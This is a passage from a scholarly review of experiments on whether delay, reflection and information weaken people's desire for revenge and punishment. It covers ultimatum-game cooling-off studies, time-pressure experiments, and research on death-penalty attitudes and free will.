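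Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008), in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, tested a longer wait with 1,250 people online. Proposers could offer either €5 or €2 out of €10. Responders accepted or rejected the offer, and only then learned that they could change their answer 24 hours later. Some people played for cash, and others for tickets, each worth €1 on average, in a lottery with six €500 prizes.

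| Study | Wait | Offer out of 10 | Rejections before or without the wait | Rejections after the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grimm and Mengel | 10 minutes | 1 | 100% | 34% |
| Grimm and Mengel | 10 minutes | 2 | 84% | 25% |
| Oechssler and colleagues, cash | 24 hours | 2 | 43% | 39% |
| Oechssler and colleagues, lottery | 24 hours | 2 | 28% | 21% |

For the same cash offer of €2, rejections fell from 84 to 25 per cent after ten minutes in Grimm and Mengel's study, but only from 43 to 39 per cent after a day in the other. The two studies therefore differ more before the wait than after it. Responders usually reject offers of about 20 per cent half the time, according to *Self regulation in ultimatum bargaining* (Kirk 2011), so Grimm and Mengel's large drop is due in part to an unusually high starting point. The size of the drop is also very uncertain, because they had only 42 responders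 in each condition and only some of these received a low offer.

The studies also differed in design. Oechssler's responders had already given an answer and, as the researchers acknowledge, may have been reluctant to contradict themselves. Grimm and Mengel's responders had not yet decided, and the questionnaire gave them something else to think about.

Of the 40 people in Oechssler's cash group who initially rejected the €2, nine accepted it a day later, while six people switched from accepting to rejecting. In the lottery group, 11 switched to accepting and three to rejecting. Only the lottery result is statistically significant, and Oechssler and colleagues conclude that cooling off reduces rejections when people see the stakes as high. But the two groups' results are too similar to establish that the stakes made the difference.

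The people who changed their minds may still have been angry. Oechssler and colleagues asked responders how they had felt while making the final decision. Even after a day, those with the unfair offer reported more anger and envy than those with the even split. Their anger was about the same in the lottery group as in the cash group. Of the 11 people in the lottery group who switched to accepting, nine said, in effect, that two tickets are better than none. One responder attributed the first rejection to "my desire to pay player A back" and the later acceptance to reason. Another had thought less about player A the second time. For these people, waiting seems to have shifted their attention from the proposer to their own interests.

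Rejection rates show whether people act on a desire to punish, but they are a crude measure of how strong that desire is. A responder rejects €2 if depriving the proposer of his €8 is worth more to her than the €2. Suppose it is worth €2.50 to her when she sees the offer and €1.80 the next day. She will reject at first and accept later, although her desire has weakened by only slightly more than a quarter. She might also switch because she needs the money more, having remembered an unpaid bill, even if she wants to punish him as much as before. To distinguish these cases, researchers could let people punish for free after the wait. Many people who refuse to pay to punish will do so when it is free, as the one-off theft games showed.

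Some responders may also reject offers as a way of complaining. Kirk reports that responders reject less when they can tell the proposer how they feel. If some rejections are complaints, some responders may accept after a wait because they no longer feel a need to complain, whether or not they still want revenge.

Other delay experiments have had mixed results. In *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* (2024), Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues group the earlier ultimatum studies by result. In four, including Grimm and Mengel's and Neo, Yu and colleagues' *The effects of time delay in reciprocity games* (2013), people rejected fewer offers after a delay. In another, they rejected more. Six studies of delay, time pressure or mental load, including Oechssler's and Bosman, Sonnemans and Zeelenberg's *Emotions, rejections, and cooling off in the ultimatum game* (2001), did not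 confirm that people reject less when they can think for longer.

### A few seconds more or less

Anger hardly fades in a few seconds, so experiments with hurried decisions can separate thinking from cooling down better than long delays can. Most of these experiments start from a dual-process theory, in which people choose through a fast, intuitive process and a slow, deliberate one that can override it. If revenge is intuitive and restraint is deliberate, people should punish more when they have to hurry or remember a string of digits while deciding.

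In *The dual-process approach to human sociality*, Capraro (2019) explains why such methods are hard to interpret. People under a time limit can start thinking while they are still reading the instructions. The limit is typically five to ten seconds, and people may make a first decision much sooner. Some participants also miss the deadline. Excluding them may leave an unrepresentative sample, but including them means that some people in the time-pressure group didn't decide quickly. Memory tasks can reduce people's capacity to reason but can't increase it.

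Philippsen and colleagues tried both hurrying people and slowing them down. Participants played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, each with a new computer-simulated partner. After each round, they could pay to punish the partner, who lost ten cents for every cent they spent.

In the first experiment, with 206 participants, one group had five seconds to decide on punishment and the other had no time limit. The median decision took 2.4 seconds in the first group and 3.5 in the second, so the limit reduced thinking time by only about a second.

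People in a hurry punish more at random, so counting punishments would be misleading here. Philippsen and colleagues therefore used a statistical model in which *m* is the probability that a participant who cooperated punishes a partner because he defected, and *b* is the probability that she punishes for no particular reason. She punishes a defector with probability *m* + (1 − *m*) × *b*. The researchers can estimate *b* from how often people punish after both players have cooperated, when there is nothing to punish. To take invented numbers, if *m* is 0.60 and *b* is 0.05, she punishes 62 per cent of defectors. If hurrying reduces *m* to 0.55 and raises *b* to 0.15, she still punishes 62 per cent, but fewer of them because they defected.

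Hurrying reduced *m* and raised *b*. It also made participants who had defected more likely to punish partners who had cooperated. An earlier experiment by the same research group had similar results using a distracting task instead of a time limit. So people with less time or mental capacity seem to punish less selectively and to punish the actual offence less.

In the second experiment, 508 people either decided immediately or had to wait 30 seconds and think carefully about what to do next. Those who waited were more likely to punish a partner who had exploited them. The effect was small, but it goes against the idea that revenge is an impulse that thinking would stop. Philippsen and colleagues call this punishment moral, but they acknowledge that it could be retaliation, since the defectors had cost the participants money. If so, thinking made people slightly more vengeful. People who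 had themselves defected also punished fellow defectors more after thinking, and it would be hard for them to justify this by appealing to a rule they had just broken.

A third experiment varied what people thought about during the 30 seconds. Some of the 527 participants considered whether punishing was profitable and how it would affect their own balance. The others considered how fair the partner had been and "whether your partner deserves a punishment for this behavior". Participants who thought about fairness punished exploitation more, but their instructions came close to suggesting an answer. Because no group thought freely, it also isn't clear whether the fairness instructions increased punishment or the profit instructions reduced it. Even people who thought about their own balance were quite likely to punish a partner who had exploited them, though they had nothing to gain.

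A fully informed person would eventually consider both fairness and her own interests, but we can't tell from the experiment which would then matter more to her.

The broader literature doesn't show that revenge itself is intuitive or deliberate. In *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality*, a meta-analysis of research on social decisions, Capraro (2024) finds that intuition favours self-preservation. Intuitively, people avoid being harmed, avoid harming others (especially when doing so would put themselves at risk), and dislike getting less than others. The last two tendencies conflict when someone receives an unfair offer, because she dislikes getting less but is reluctant to harm the proposer by rejecting it. A quick rejection may therefore come from that dislike rather than from wanting the proposer to suffer.

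### Victims and onlookers

Hurrying may affect victims and onlookers differently. Maeda, Kumai and Hashimoto (2022), in *Potential influence of decision time on punishment behavior and its evaluation*, told 46 Japanese students that another person had kept all of 1,200 yen when he could have shared it. Half of the students were in the position of the person who got nothing, and the other half were onlookers. Each student had 400 yen, and every 100 yen they spent took 300 yen from the selfish person. They first decided within five seconds, and later decided again without a time limit.

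On average, the victims took 783 yen from him when they had to hurry and 509 when they did not. The onlookers took 822 when hurried and 913 when not, a difference too small to be reliable. In another experiment, with 91 students, one member of each group had supposedly contributed nothing to a public goods game. Students who thought they were playing only once reduced the penalty from 518 to 368 yen after thinking it over. Students who expected to play again with the same group reduced it only from 504 to 440 yen, which could be due to chance.

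One explanation is that victims are angrier than onlookers, so their anger can subside more. Victims have also lost money, and with time to think, they may regret spending more of it on punishment. An onlooker is more likely to have punished because she thought the selfish person deserved it, and thinking longer gives her no obvious reason to change her mind. If this is right, careful thought may weaken revenge more than retribution.

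The details of the experiment suggest another explanation. Between the two decisions, the students rated people who punish. They thought better of onlookers who punished than of victims who did, and better of people who punished after careful thought than of people who did so immediately. Making these ratings may have embarrassed victims about their own first choice, while onlookers had no such reason to reconsider. The hurried decision always came first, so the experiment can't separate the effects of thinking, cooling down and being asked a second time. And with only 23 students in each group, a few people could have produced the difference.

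Philippsen's participants were victims too, yet they punished more after thinking. Punishment was much cheaper in that experiment, where each cent spent took ten cents from the offender, than in Maeda's, where each yen spent took three. People considering an almost free punishment may think mainly about what the offender deserves, whereas a high price draws their attention to what they are giving up. If so, the victims in Maeda's experiment may have wanted the selfish person to suffer just as much the second time, but decided it was too expensive.

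### Self-control in the service of punishment

Knoch and colleagues (2006) used magnetic pulses to disrupt responders' right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that is important for self-control. The responders then accepted unfair offers more often, although they still judged them unfair. If self-control is what stops people from taking revenge, the disruption should have made them reject more offers. It seems that the money tempted them and that rejecting it takes self-control.

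Grimm and Mengel discuss this interpretation but prefer another, that the same area restrains an emotional impulse to reject. They think their own results support it, because people rejected less after a delay. But both results could be right. A responder may be tempted both to hit back and to take the money. Ten minutes with a questionnaire may weaken her urge to hit back, while the magnetic pulses leave her sense of injustice intact but make it harder for her to give up money to act on it.

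Either way, Knoch's responders did not really become more forgiving when they accepted. Someone who still believes in a punishment but gives it up because she can't resist €2 has not reflected on her desire for revenge.

The effect of thinking longer may also depend on how serious the offence is. In *Fast to Forgive, Slow to Retaliate*, Ferguson, Maltby and colleagues (2014) gave 204 British students 64 offers each, supposedly from other students, ranging from an even split to 90:10. The students had to look at each offer for 1, 2, 8 or 15 seconds before responding. The researchers expected people to tolerate mild unfairness at first, because its meaning is uncertain and a quarrel can do harm, but to resent it when they had longer to think. They expected people to reject gross unfairness however long they had.

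The results fit this prediction, but only weakly. The length of the delay made no reliable difference overall. Its effect did depend on how unfair the offer was, with longer delays making students less willing to accept 60:40 splits, but this result would have narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance if the researchers had not predicted its direction. After the one-second delay, students who decided faster were more likely to accept 60:40 and to reject 90:10, though both correlations were only about 0.2. These fast responses might not reflect intuition, because people also decide quickly when they find a decision easy, for example because they have already resolved never to accept 90:10.

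Even so, the kind of person Ferguson and colleagues have in mind is easy to recognise. Someone laughs off a remark at dinner and realises only on the way home that it was an insult. She is less calm by then because she understands the remark better. When an offence takes some thought to notice, thinking can create a desire for revenge.

### Anger from somewhere else

Some of the anger that people bring to a decision has nothing to do with the person they are judging. In *Sober Second Thought* (1998), Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock used a film clip to make people angry, then asked them to judge unrelated cases in which someone's negligence had caused an injury. The anger made people more punitive, but less so if they expected to explain their judgements afterwards. People who expected this were no less angry than the others but paid more attention to the facts of each case.

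Reflection should remove this sort of influence. If Leah realises she is voting against Mateo's project partly because a stranger shouted at her on the bus, she has a reason to discount some of her anger, and the experiment suggests she could do so while still angry. But people who have to explain themselves may also just hide a desire they still have. Brandt excluded praise and blame from his procedure for testing desires, and Leah's vote is secret, so she will never have to explain it.

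In a follow-up, *Rage and Reason* (1999), Goldberg, Lerner and Tetlock showed people a serious crime and varied what they learned about the criminal's fate. Anger about the crime made people more punitive in unrelated cases only if the criminal had escaped punishment, even though people who learned that he had received a fitting punishment were just as angry.

People seem to have wanted somebody to be punished, and to have directed this wish at the next available person when the criminal got away. If anger simply made them harsh, the criminal's fate should not have mattered. A careless driver doesn't deserve a harsher penalty because a criminal escaped his, so this effect is unlikely to survive reflection. But the wish to see the criminal himself punished might outlast the anger. His punishment satisfied that wish while people were still angry, which suggests that it was not just a symptom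 of their anger.

Stress from an unrelated source may have similar effects. Vinkers (2013) tested 80 men in the ultimatum game, either directly after a stressful task or 75 minutes later. The men tested later rejected fewer offers of 30 per cent, which are neither clearly fair nor clearly insulting. The proposers had not caused the stress, so a man's decision to punish one of them could depend on how long ago something unrelated had stressed him.

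### What people do while they wait

The effect of a delay depends on what people do with it. *Retribution and emotional regulation* (2011) describes five experiments on costly punishment by victims and third parties. Overall, delays reduced punishment by reducing negative emotions. But only people who spent the delay on a distracting task punished less. People who ruminated, or dwelt on their feelings, punished more. For people who tried to interpret the event differently, which psychologists call reappraisal, the delay made no difference. After the delay, the ruminators punished more than either of the other groups.

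These results make delays a doubtful test of reflection. Someone who has been busy with a puzzle comes back calmer because she hasn't been thinking about the offence, whereas Brandt's procedure would have her think about it repeatedly and vividly. The questionnaire in Grimm and Mengel's experiment probably distracted people in the same way. In one version, responders answered questions about things like favourite colours, and in another they took something similar to an intelligence test. In a third they gave opinions on social justice, which might have kept the unfair offer in mind, but Grimm and Mengel found no difference between the versions. But each version had so few responders that they could have missed one.

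Of the three groups, the reappraisers came closest to reflecting, because they considered the event and tried to understand it differently. The delay had no effect on how much they punished. But reappraisal, as psychologists practise it, means looking for an interpretation that makes a person feel better, and that interpretation may be false. Leah could calm herself by supposing that Mateo had an unhappy childhood, even if he didn't.

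People also find it hard to avoid thinking of revenge when they try to make themselves less angry. In *Failure to reappraise* (Perchtold-Stefan, Fink and colleagues, 2021), 73 female students imagined six irritating situations. In one, a friend who promised to water your plants lets most of them die because your flat is too far away. For each situation, the students had three minutes to list as many ways as they could of looking at it that would make them less angry. They produced 36 ideas each on average, of which 3.5 were about getting even. In a separate test, they thought up ways to take revenge on people who had treated them unfairly. Students who came up with more ideas in that test also tended to list more revenge ideas when they were trying to calm down.

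For people who have long suffered at the hands of others, how they dwell on it may matter more than how much time has passed. Zhao and Zheng (2024), in *The effect of peer victimization on adolescents' revenge*, surveyed 6,622 Chinese pupils who had been bullied. They distinguished pupils who mainly replayed the details of what had happened from those who mainly asked themselves why it had happened and what it would lead to. Among pupils who replayed the details, an increase of one standard deviation in bullying came with an increase of 0.30 standard deviations in the desire for revenge, even after allowing for a tendency to see hostility in ambiguous behaviour. Among the others, the increase was only 0.01 standard deviations.

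The survey covered a single point in time, so it can't show that replaying the details causes vengefulness. Pupils who badly want revenge may find it harder to stop replaying the details, and those who ask why may have had bullies whose behaviour was easier to explain. But if the way pupils think does affect their desire for revenge, that is a problem for Brandt, because his procedure would have Leah do something very like what the most vengeful pupils do. If she thought more abstractly, about why Mateo behaves as he does and what her vote would lead to, the same facts might leave her with a different desire.

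### Revenge after months or years

People can want revenge for far longer than the delays used in laboratory experiments. Zhao and Zheng describe revenge as planned and delayed, unlike most aggression in response to provocation, and attribute its persistence mainly to the way people think. In 1940, Udham Singh shot Michael O'Dwyer, who had been governor of Punjab at the time of the Amritsar massacre nearly 21 years earlier. Singh said that he had a grudge against O'Dwyer and that O'Dwyer deserved to die. His case shows that a desire for revenge can outlast an ordinary fit of temper, though he also had political reasons, and nobody knows how many people wanted the same revenge in 1919 but had lost interest by 1940.

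We know more about how common desires for revenge are than about how long they last. McGaughey, Delaney and colleagues (2025), in *The Psychosocial and Contextual Predictors of Revenge Desire and Attitudes*, cite a study of students in which 64 per cent had wanted revenge, 19 per cent had acted on it and 1.6 per cent had used physical violence. In a more recent study, 97 per cent had thought about revenge, and again 19 per cent said they had acted on those thoughts. Most people who want revenge therefore never take it, and their restraint doesn't show that the desire has gone. In many of the experiments on delay, the only evidence that people had cooled down was that they punished less.

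McGaughey and colleagues reviewed 14 studies of crime victims and found that those with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress tended to have a stronger desire for revenge. Other research links a long-lasting desire for revenge to depression, anxiety and a lower quality of life. Most of the reviewed studies measured symptoms and desire for revenge at the same time, so the symptoms could sustain the desire, the desire could sustain the symptoms, or a worse crime could cause both. If the symptoms sustain the desire, some victims want revenge for years because they have never been able to think about the crime calmly, and the persistence of their desire is little evidence about the effect of reflection. Singh's grudge may have lasted for this reason or because it was a settled conviction, and we can't tell which from its length alone.

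The best evidence on what can weaken such a desire comes from four randomised trials in the same review. Researchers assigned some victims to restorative justice conferences, where victims and offenders discuss the crime and its effects, and the others to the ordinary criminal process. Victims who attended a conference had less desire for violent revenge. Time passed for both groups, so time alone can't explain the difference. The conferences let victims learn things about the offender that they could not have worked out by waiting, and often hear an apology. However, the people who ran the conferences knew which group each victim was in. A victim who no longer wants to use violence may also still want the offender to suffer in some other way.

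## Do people want less punishment once they know more about crime and sentencing?

Most experiments on informed opinion teach people general facts about punishment, whereas victims who meet an offender learn about one person and one crime. Many of these experiments concern the death penalty and test a claim that US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall made in 1972 about what Americans would think of executions if they knew more.

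### Marshall's informed citizen

In *Furman v. Georgia*, Marshall (1972) argued that the death penalty violated the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment, partly because the public found it morally unacceptable. He gave little weight to polls suggesting that the public accepted it, because Americans knew almost nothing about capital punishment. He thought the right question was whether Americans would find it shocking, unjust and unacceptable if they knew its purposes and its flaws.

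This standard resembles the theories of idealised preferences, but it assumes only that people are informed. Marshall wrote that citizens did not have to be rational, and that the test depended on their emotional reactions once they were informed. Harsanyi also required careful reasoning and a suitable state of mind.

Most of the facts on Marshall's list concern consequences. He wrote that the death penalty deters murder no better than life imprisonment and costs more. He added that convicted murderers are usually model prisoners and almost always obey the law after their release. He was nearly certain that these facts would convince average citizens that the death penalty was unwise, but he saw that a desire for retribution might keep them from finding it immoral. He set this problem aside because he could not believe that Americans would "ever knowingly support purposeless vengeance".

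Later researchers were less confident. They predicted that information would not move people who support the death penalty as retribution, which makes their work relevant to vengefulness. Thomas, in *Eighth Amendment Challenges to the Death Penalty*, traces public support to the belief that death is the right punishment for some acts whatever else it achieves, and the belief that it deters. Evidence against deterrence should end support among people who want executions only as a means of preventing murder, but not among those who want murderers to die for its own sake.

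However, the researchers measured which sentence people favour, not whether they want the offender to suffer. A person can turn against executions and still hope that murderers spend forty miserable years in a cell, or believe that justice requires an execution but take no satisfaction in it.

### Essays and courses

Sarat and Vidmar (1976) ran the first test, reported in *Public Opinion, the Death Penalty, and the Eighth Amendment*. They gave 181 randomly chosen residents of Amherst, Massachusetts, one of four essays. The first was about the weak evidence for deterrence. The second covered other criticisms, such as discrimination, botched executions and the mental effects of years on death row. The third combined the two, and the fourth had nothing to do with the death penalty. Support for the death penalty fell substantially among people who read about it, but most still did not oppose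 it. People who strongly endorsed retribution hardly changed their minds, while others changed more. The session lasted an hour and left no time for discussion.

A Canadian experiment five years later gave people more time and had a much larger effect. Vidmar and Dittenhoffer had students read a 3,500-word essay and further material in the library, then discuss it in groups (described in Clarke, Lambert and Whitt, *Executing the Innocent*, 2001). About half the students supported the death penalty at the start. Afterwards, 24 per cent supported it and 71 per cent opposed it. But only 39 students took part, including a comparison group, so a few changes of mind could have produced most of the shift.

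Bohm, Clark and Aveni (1991) tested the effect of a whole course on the death penalty. Over four years, 190 students at a university in Alabama took the 40-hour class, and 82 students in other classes served as a comparison. Support fell modestly, and most students still favoured the death penalty at the end. In two of the years, the researchers sorted the supporters by how far they agreed with eight retributive statements. Support fell significantly only among those who agreed less. However, those two classes had 99 students in total, some of whom opposed the death penalty from the start, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate drop among the more retributive supporters.

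When Ellsworth and Ross (1983) surveyed 500 people in northern California, most of those with a firm view of the death penalty said they would keep that view even if they turned out to be wrong about deterrence. Such predictions can be mistaken, but these are consistent with an experiment by Clarke and colleagues, in which an essay reporting that there is little evidence of deterrence had only a very small effect on readers' views of the death penalty.

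None of these people was fully informed. In a recent test, 122 students at a small Catholic university in the north-eastern United States took a semester-long course. Their average score on a quiz about the death penalty rose from 49 to 64 per cent, so they were still wrong or unsure about more than a third of the questions at the end. Their opposition to the death penalty rose from 30.3 to 32.5 on a scale from 11 to 55, but their willingness to watch an execution or help carry one out did not change significantly.

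It is also debatable which facts a fully informed person would have. Earlier tests commonly assumed that there is one objective set of facts to teach. Kennedy-Kollar and Mandery tried to avoid this assumption in *Testing the Marshall Hypothesis and its Antithesis* (2010), and were as interested in whether information changes the views of death penalty opponents as in whether it changes those of supporters. Marshall's list consists almost entirely of points against the death penalty, so a drop in support after an hour of such points may be due to the one-sided selection.

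### Ten years later

Bohm and Vogel (2004), in *More than ten years after*, followed up 120 students who had taken the Alabama course in 1988 or 1989. Support for the death penalty fell during the course, but was back at its original level two to three years later. After more than ten years, it was slightly higher again, though only 69 of the original students responded.

If the students forgot what they had learned, their later answers were less informed, and their opinion at the end of the course is the better guide to what they would want if they knew the facts. If they remembered the facts but returned to their old view anyway, the course probably never changed what they cared about. Some may have told their instructor, who was also the researcher, what they thought he wanted to hear. National opinion may also have influenced them, since American support for the death penalty peaked at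 80 per cent in 1994. A quiz at each follow-up would help separate forgetting from the other explanations.

The rebound is consistent with Brandt's view. His test requires people to go over the facts repeatedly and vividly, and a graduate who last thought about execution statistics in 1989 is not doing that.

### Death or life in prison

Support for the death penalty also depends on whether people can choose other sentences. In *The Death Penalty Attitudes of Social Work Students*, Kennedy and Tripodi found that 32 per cent of 406 students supported it when they considered it alone, but only 11 per cent did when they could choose other sentences. *The Misperception of Public Opinion Toward Capital Punishment* (1996) reports that support among the general public vanishes when people can choose life without parole combined with restitution.

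People who switch to life without parole still favor one of the harshest sentences a court can impose. Some may prefer it because they think it is worse than death. Marshall acknowledged that some people would rather die than spend a lifetime in prison. So even if the courses had turned every student against the death penalty, they might still have wanted murderers to suffer as much as before.

Life without parole also removes one practical reason for wanting an execution, the fear that the murderer will get out. If that fear was someone's main reason, her support for the death penalty was never vengeful. Researchers could test whether people want revenge by asking them to choose between two sentences that protect the public equally well but differ in how unpleasant they are for the prisoner.

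### Convicting the wrong person

Facts about deterrence may be the wrong ones to give a retributivist. Clarke and colleagues argue that someone who justifies executions by the offender's guilt needs to know whether the people on death row are guilty. Even if she rejects every argument from consequences, she has reason to reconsider when she learns how often courts sentence innocent people to death. When they wrote, American states had freed about one innocent prisoner from death row for every five to seven they had executed. Illinois had exonerated thirteen and executed twelve.

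In their pilot experiment, 107 criminal justice students read a short essay about innocent prisoners, and 103 read one about the general reasons for punishment. Beforehand, 60 per cent of the students supported the death penalty. Most of those who read about innocent prisoners supported it less strongly afterwards, but only a few changed their position dramatically. In *The Impact of Information on an Individual's Support of the Death Penalty*, Lambert and Clarke (2001) gave similar essays to 730 students. The essay about innocence reduced support significantly, but the one about deterrence did not. However, among the 122 students at the Catholic university, those who knew the facts about innocence were no more opposed to the death penalty than those who did not.

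The pilot's results don't separate retributivists from other supporters, so they can't establish that the argument works on retributivists, for whom it was meant. Clarke and colleagues cite a survey of 707 undergraduates that gives some reason to doubt that it does. Of the students who supported the death penalty, 63 per cent believed that innocent people had been executed, and 61 per cent thought that executing even one innocent person was unacceptable, so at least 24 per cent of supporters must have held both beliefs. These students already had the relevant information, so if their position was a mistake, correcting it would take better reasoning.

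A retributivist who is persuaded by learning that the state sometimes punishes innocent people may still want murderers to suffer just as much. She is unwilling to risk punishing the innocent, but that gives her no reason to feel differently about a man who certainly killed someone. Leah, by contrast, discovers that somebody else sent the worst of the messages she blamed on Mateo, which removes part of what she holds against him.

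### The details of one case

People who complain that courts are too lenient are often thinking of no particular offender, or of the kind who makes the news. They tend to be less severe when they learn more about a case. In experiments Doob and Roberts ran for Canada's Department of Justice in the early 1980s, people read about the same sentence in either a newspaper report or a summary of the court documents. In one experiment, 63 per cent of the newspaper readers thought the sentence was too lenient, compared with 19 per cent of those who read the summary.

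Jurors know much more about a case than newspaper readers do. In the Tasmanian Jury Sentencing Study, Warner and colleagues (2011) surveyed 698 jurors from 138 trials that ended in conviction. The researchers asked the jurors to suggest a sentence before they knew the judge's, and more than half suggested a more lenient one. When they learned the actual sentence, 90 per cent called it very or fairly appropriate. Yet when asked about sentencing in general, many of the same jurors still said that courts were too soft on violent and sexual offenders.

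That last finding suggests that the trial did not make the jurors less punitive in general. They judged the defendant by what they had heard about him, but still relied on their imagination when judging other offenders. A juror who wants ten years for rapists in general, but thinks six is right for the defendant she watched for a week, may be picturing someone worse than him. Her wish that people should suffer in proportion to their wrongs could be unchanged. The 90 per cent approval is also partly ambiguous, because jurors may defer to a judge who has explained the reasons for a sentence.

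Details about a case can also make people want more punishment. Kennedy and Tripodi found the least support for the death penalty when students read about cases with mitigating facts about the crime and the defendant. But in another experiment, people who read a statement about how a murder had affected the victim's family voted for death more often than people who did not. The effect was strongest among those who already favoured the death penalty. A fully informed person would know about both the murderer's childhood and the family's grief, but few experiments have given people both at comparable length.

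Still, this kind of change is closer to a change in vengefulness than anything the courses achieved. Facts about an offender's history or state of mind bear on what he did and how much he is to blame, and the desire to see him suffer for its own sake can depend on such facts. Someone who learns that a robber was seventeen and acting on his brother's orders may want him to suffer less, for reasons that have nothing to do with crime rates. We can't tell from the surveys of sentencing preferences how often that happens, because people can also recommend a shorter sentence out of fairness while disliking the offender as much as ever.

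### The price of a prison sentence

In *Justice at any cost?*, Aharoni and colleagues (2019) tested whether people consider the cost of prison when they recommend sentences. In two experiments, with 109 and 398 undergraduates, participants chose shorter sentences when they were told what imprisonment costs. When they weren't told, their sentences were no shorter than when they believed a third party would pay. People seem to treat punishment as if it were free unless they are reminded of the cost. Judges may do the same. In a later experiment by Aharoni and colleagues, 87 Minnesota judges sentenced a fictional robber, and those who had read about the harmful consequences of imprisonment gave shorter sentences.

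Learning about costs is part of reflection, since a person who has forgotten that somebody must pay for a prison cell is missing a relevant fact. But it affects how much punishment people are willing to pay for, and they can want something just as much after learning its price. Participants recommended a longer sentence when a third party would pay, and that sentence is a better measure of how much punishment they wanted. Similarly, Leah might vote to keep Mateo's project if she learned that closing it would put two blameless assistants out of work, but she would still be sorry to see him get his money.

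The judges' case is harder to classify. They read about the negative consequences of imprisonment, and if these included harm to the prisoner, a judge may have concluded that a given number of years in prison causes more suffering than she had realised. She could then shorten the sentence while still wanting the offender to suffer as much as she first intended.

### Talking it over

Ten minutes of reading alone allows little reflection, but some researchers have given people a chance to discuss punishment at length. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of the public answers a survey, questions experts and argues in small groups, and then answers the survey again. In the first one, held in Manchester in 1994, about 300 people from across Britain spent a weekend discussing crime. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell (2002), in *Considered Opinions*, report that the share who thought sending more offenders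 to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57 to 38 per cent. The share strongly against sending a sixteen-year-old first-time burglar to an ordinary prison rose from 33 to 50 per cent. Hough and Park (2002) surveyed participants again about ten months later and found that part of the change had lasted.

The first of these questions is about how well prison reduces crime. A person can conclude that it does little and still think that burglars deserve prison, so the fall from 57 to 38 per cent mainly reflects a change in beliefs about its effectiveness. The burglar question comes closer to measuring what punishment people want. But the burglar is young and has no record, so many people would be lenient anyway, and participants may have turned against prison because they had heard that it makes young offenders worse.

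In *A matter of judgement*, Indermaur and colleagues (2012) found a less lasting effect in Australia. They gave some respondents from an earlier national survey information about sentencing and a chance to discuss it, and compared them with respondents who had neither. The first group became less punitive and more confident in the courts, but these changes had disappeared by the time the researchers contacted them again months later.

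The British participants spent a whole weekend together and could question politicians and experts, which may explain why more of the change lasted. Apart from anything they learn, people who have to defend a harsh view to strangers in a discussion may soften it to seem reasonable. If that happened in Australia, we would expect the old answers to return once the group had gone home.

### Reading the evidence one wants to read

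The evidence so far suggests that information shifts people's views slightly in the direction it supports. But a famous experiment seemed to show that evidence can drive people further apart. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) recruited 24 Stanford students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. They all read about two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and one finding that they don't. For each study, the students first saw the results and then the methods, the critics' objections and the researchers' replies.

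Guess and Coppock (2018) re-examined this experiment in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* and an online appendix. On scales from −8 to 8, supporters in the original experiment had rated the quality of the study that favoured deterrence 3.1 points above the other, while opponents had rated it 1.8 points below. After seeing only a study's results, both groups reported moving in the direction of those results. Once they had also read the details and criticisms, which gave them more opportunities to dismiss what they didn't like, supporters said they had become more supportive and opponents said they had become more opposed.

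When Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure with 118 people online, they obtained nearly the same ratings, and the two sides again reported moving apart. But people are unreliable at reporting how their opinions have changed. Several other researchers had repeated the experiment and measured opinions before and after, and none of them found that the two sides moved apart. The original design also had no group that read something different, so it couldn't show what effect the evidence had.

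Guess and Coppock therefore randomly assigned people to read different combinations of reports that supported deterrence, contradicted it or were inconclusive. According to their *Errata*, 686 people took part. People who read two reports supporting deterrence believed in it more strongly than people who read two contradicting it, by about one point on a seven-point scale, whether they supported or opposed the death penalty. Supporters of the death penalty also became less supportive, by about a third of a point for each contrary report. The effects were weaker but still present ten days later.

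An earlier experiment found that white Americans became more supportive of the death penalty when they learned that it is disproportionately applied to Black people. This result also failed to replicate in the two studies reported in *Revisiting white backlash*, one with nearly three times as many people as the original and the other with a nationally representative sample.

People can thus think badly of a report and still learn from it. This matters for reflection because, if evidence only hardened people's views, learning more might just make them more stubborn. Biased reading may slow learning, but it does not seem to push people's views away from the evidence.

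The supporters in Guess and Coppock's experiment changed their opinion of the death penalty nearly as much as their beliefs about deterrence. This need not contradict the earlier finding that supporters don't much care whether executions deter, because the experiment included only supporters who already thought that executions reduce crime. It excluded retributivists who think that executions deter nobody and want them anyway. Even so, supporters who had read two reports that executions increase crime still averaged about 5.3 on the seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral, compared with 5.9 for those who had read one report on each side. They may not have trusted two short reports, or they may have wanted murderers to die for other reasons as well.

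## Does doubting free will weaken the desire to punish?

People may want a robber to suffer less when they learn that he was acting on his brother's orders. Some philosophers and scientists argue that we should want every offender to suffer less, because whatever anyone does results from causes he did not choose. They conclude that nobody ever deserves to suffer. If they are right, a fully informed person would not believe in retribution.

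### The argument against desert

Greene and Cohen (2004), in *For the law, neuroscience changes nothing and everything*, argue against retribution from three premises. The first is that an offender deserves to suffer only if he was the ultimate source of his act and could have done otherwise even with the same genes, upbringing and brain. The second is that nobody is the ultimate source of what he does, because choices are physical events in the brain whose causes go back to before he was born. The third is that people who come to understand this will stop thinking that offenders deserve to suffer. Without that belief, people could still lock up dangerous offenders and deter others, since neither aim requires that anyone deserve to suffer.

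Greene and Cohen's argument depends on predicting how people's views will change, because the law could ignore neuroscience. A court asks whether the defendant was rational and knew what he was doing, and he may have been rational even if his decision had physical causes. But they think the public supports the law because people assume a more demanding kind of free will. Greene and Cohen expect this support for retribution to fade as neuroscience makes the causes of crime easier to see.

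To show that people do assume this, Greene and Cohen invent a murderer called Mr Puppet. A team of scientists has chosen his genes and arranged every important event in his upbringing so that he would become a criminal. He is sane and commits the crime for his own reasons, but many people hesitate to blame him. Greene and Cohen argue that forces beyond his control shaped every other murderer too, and that it should make no difference whether somebody planned the result.

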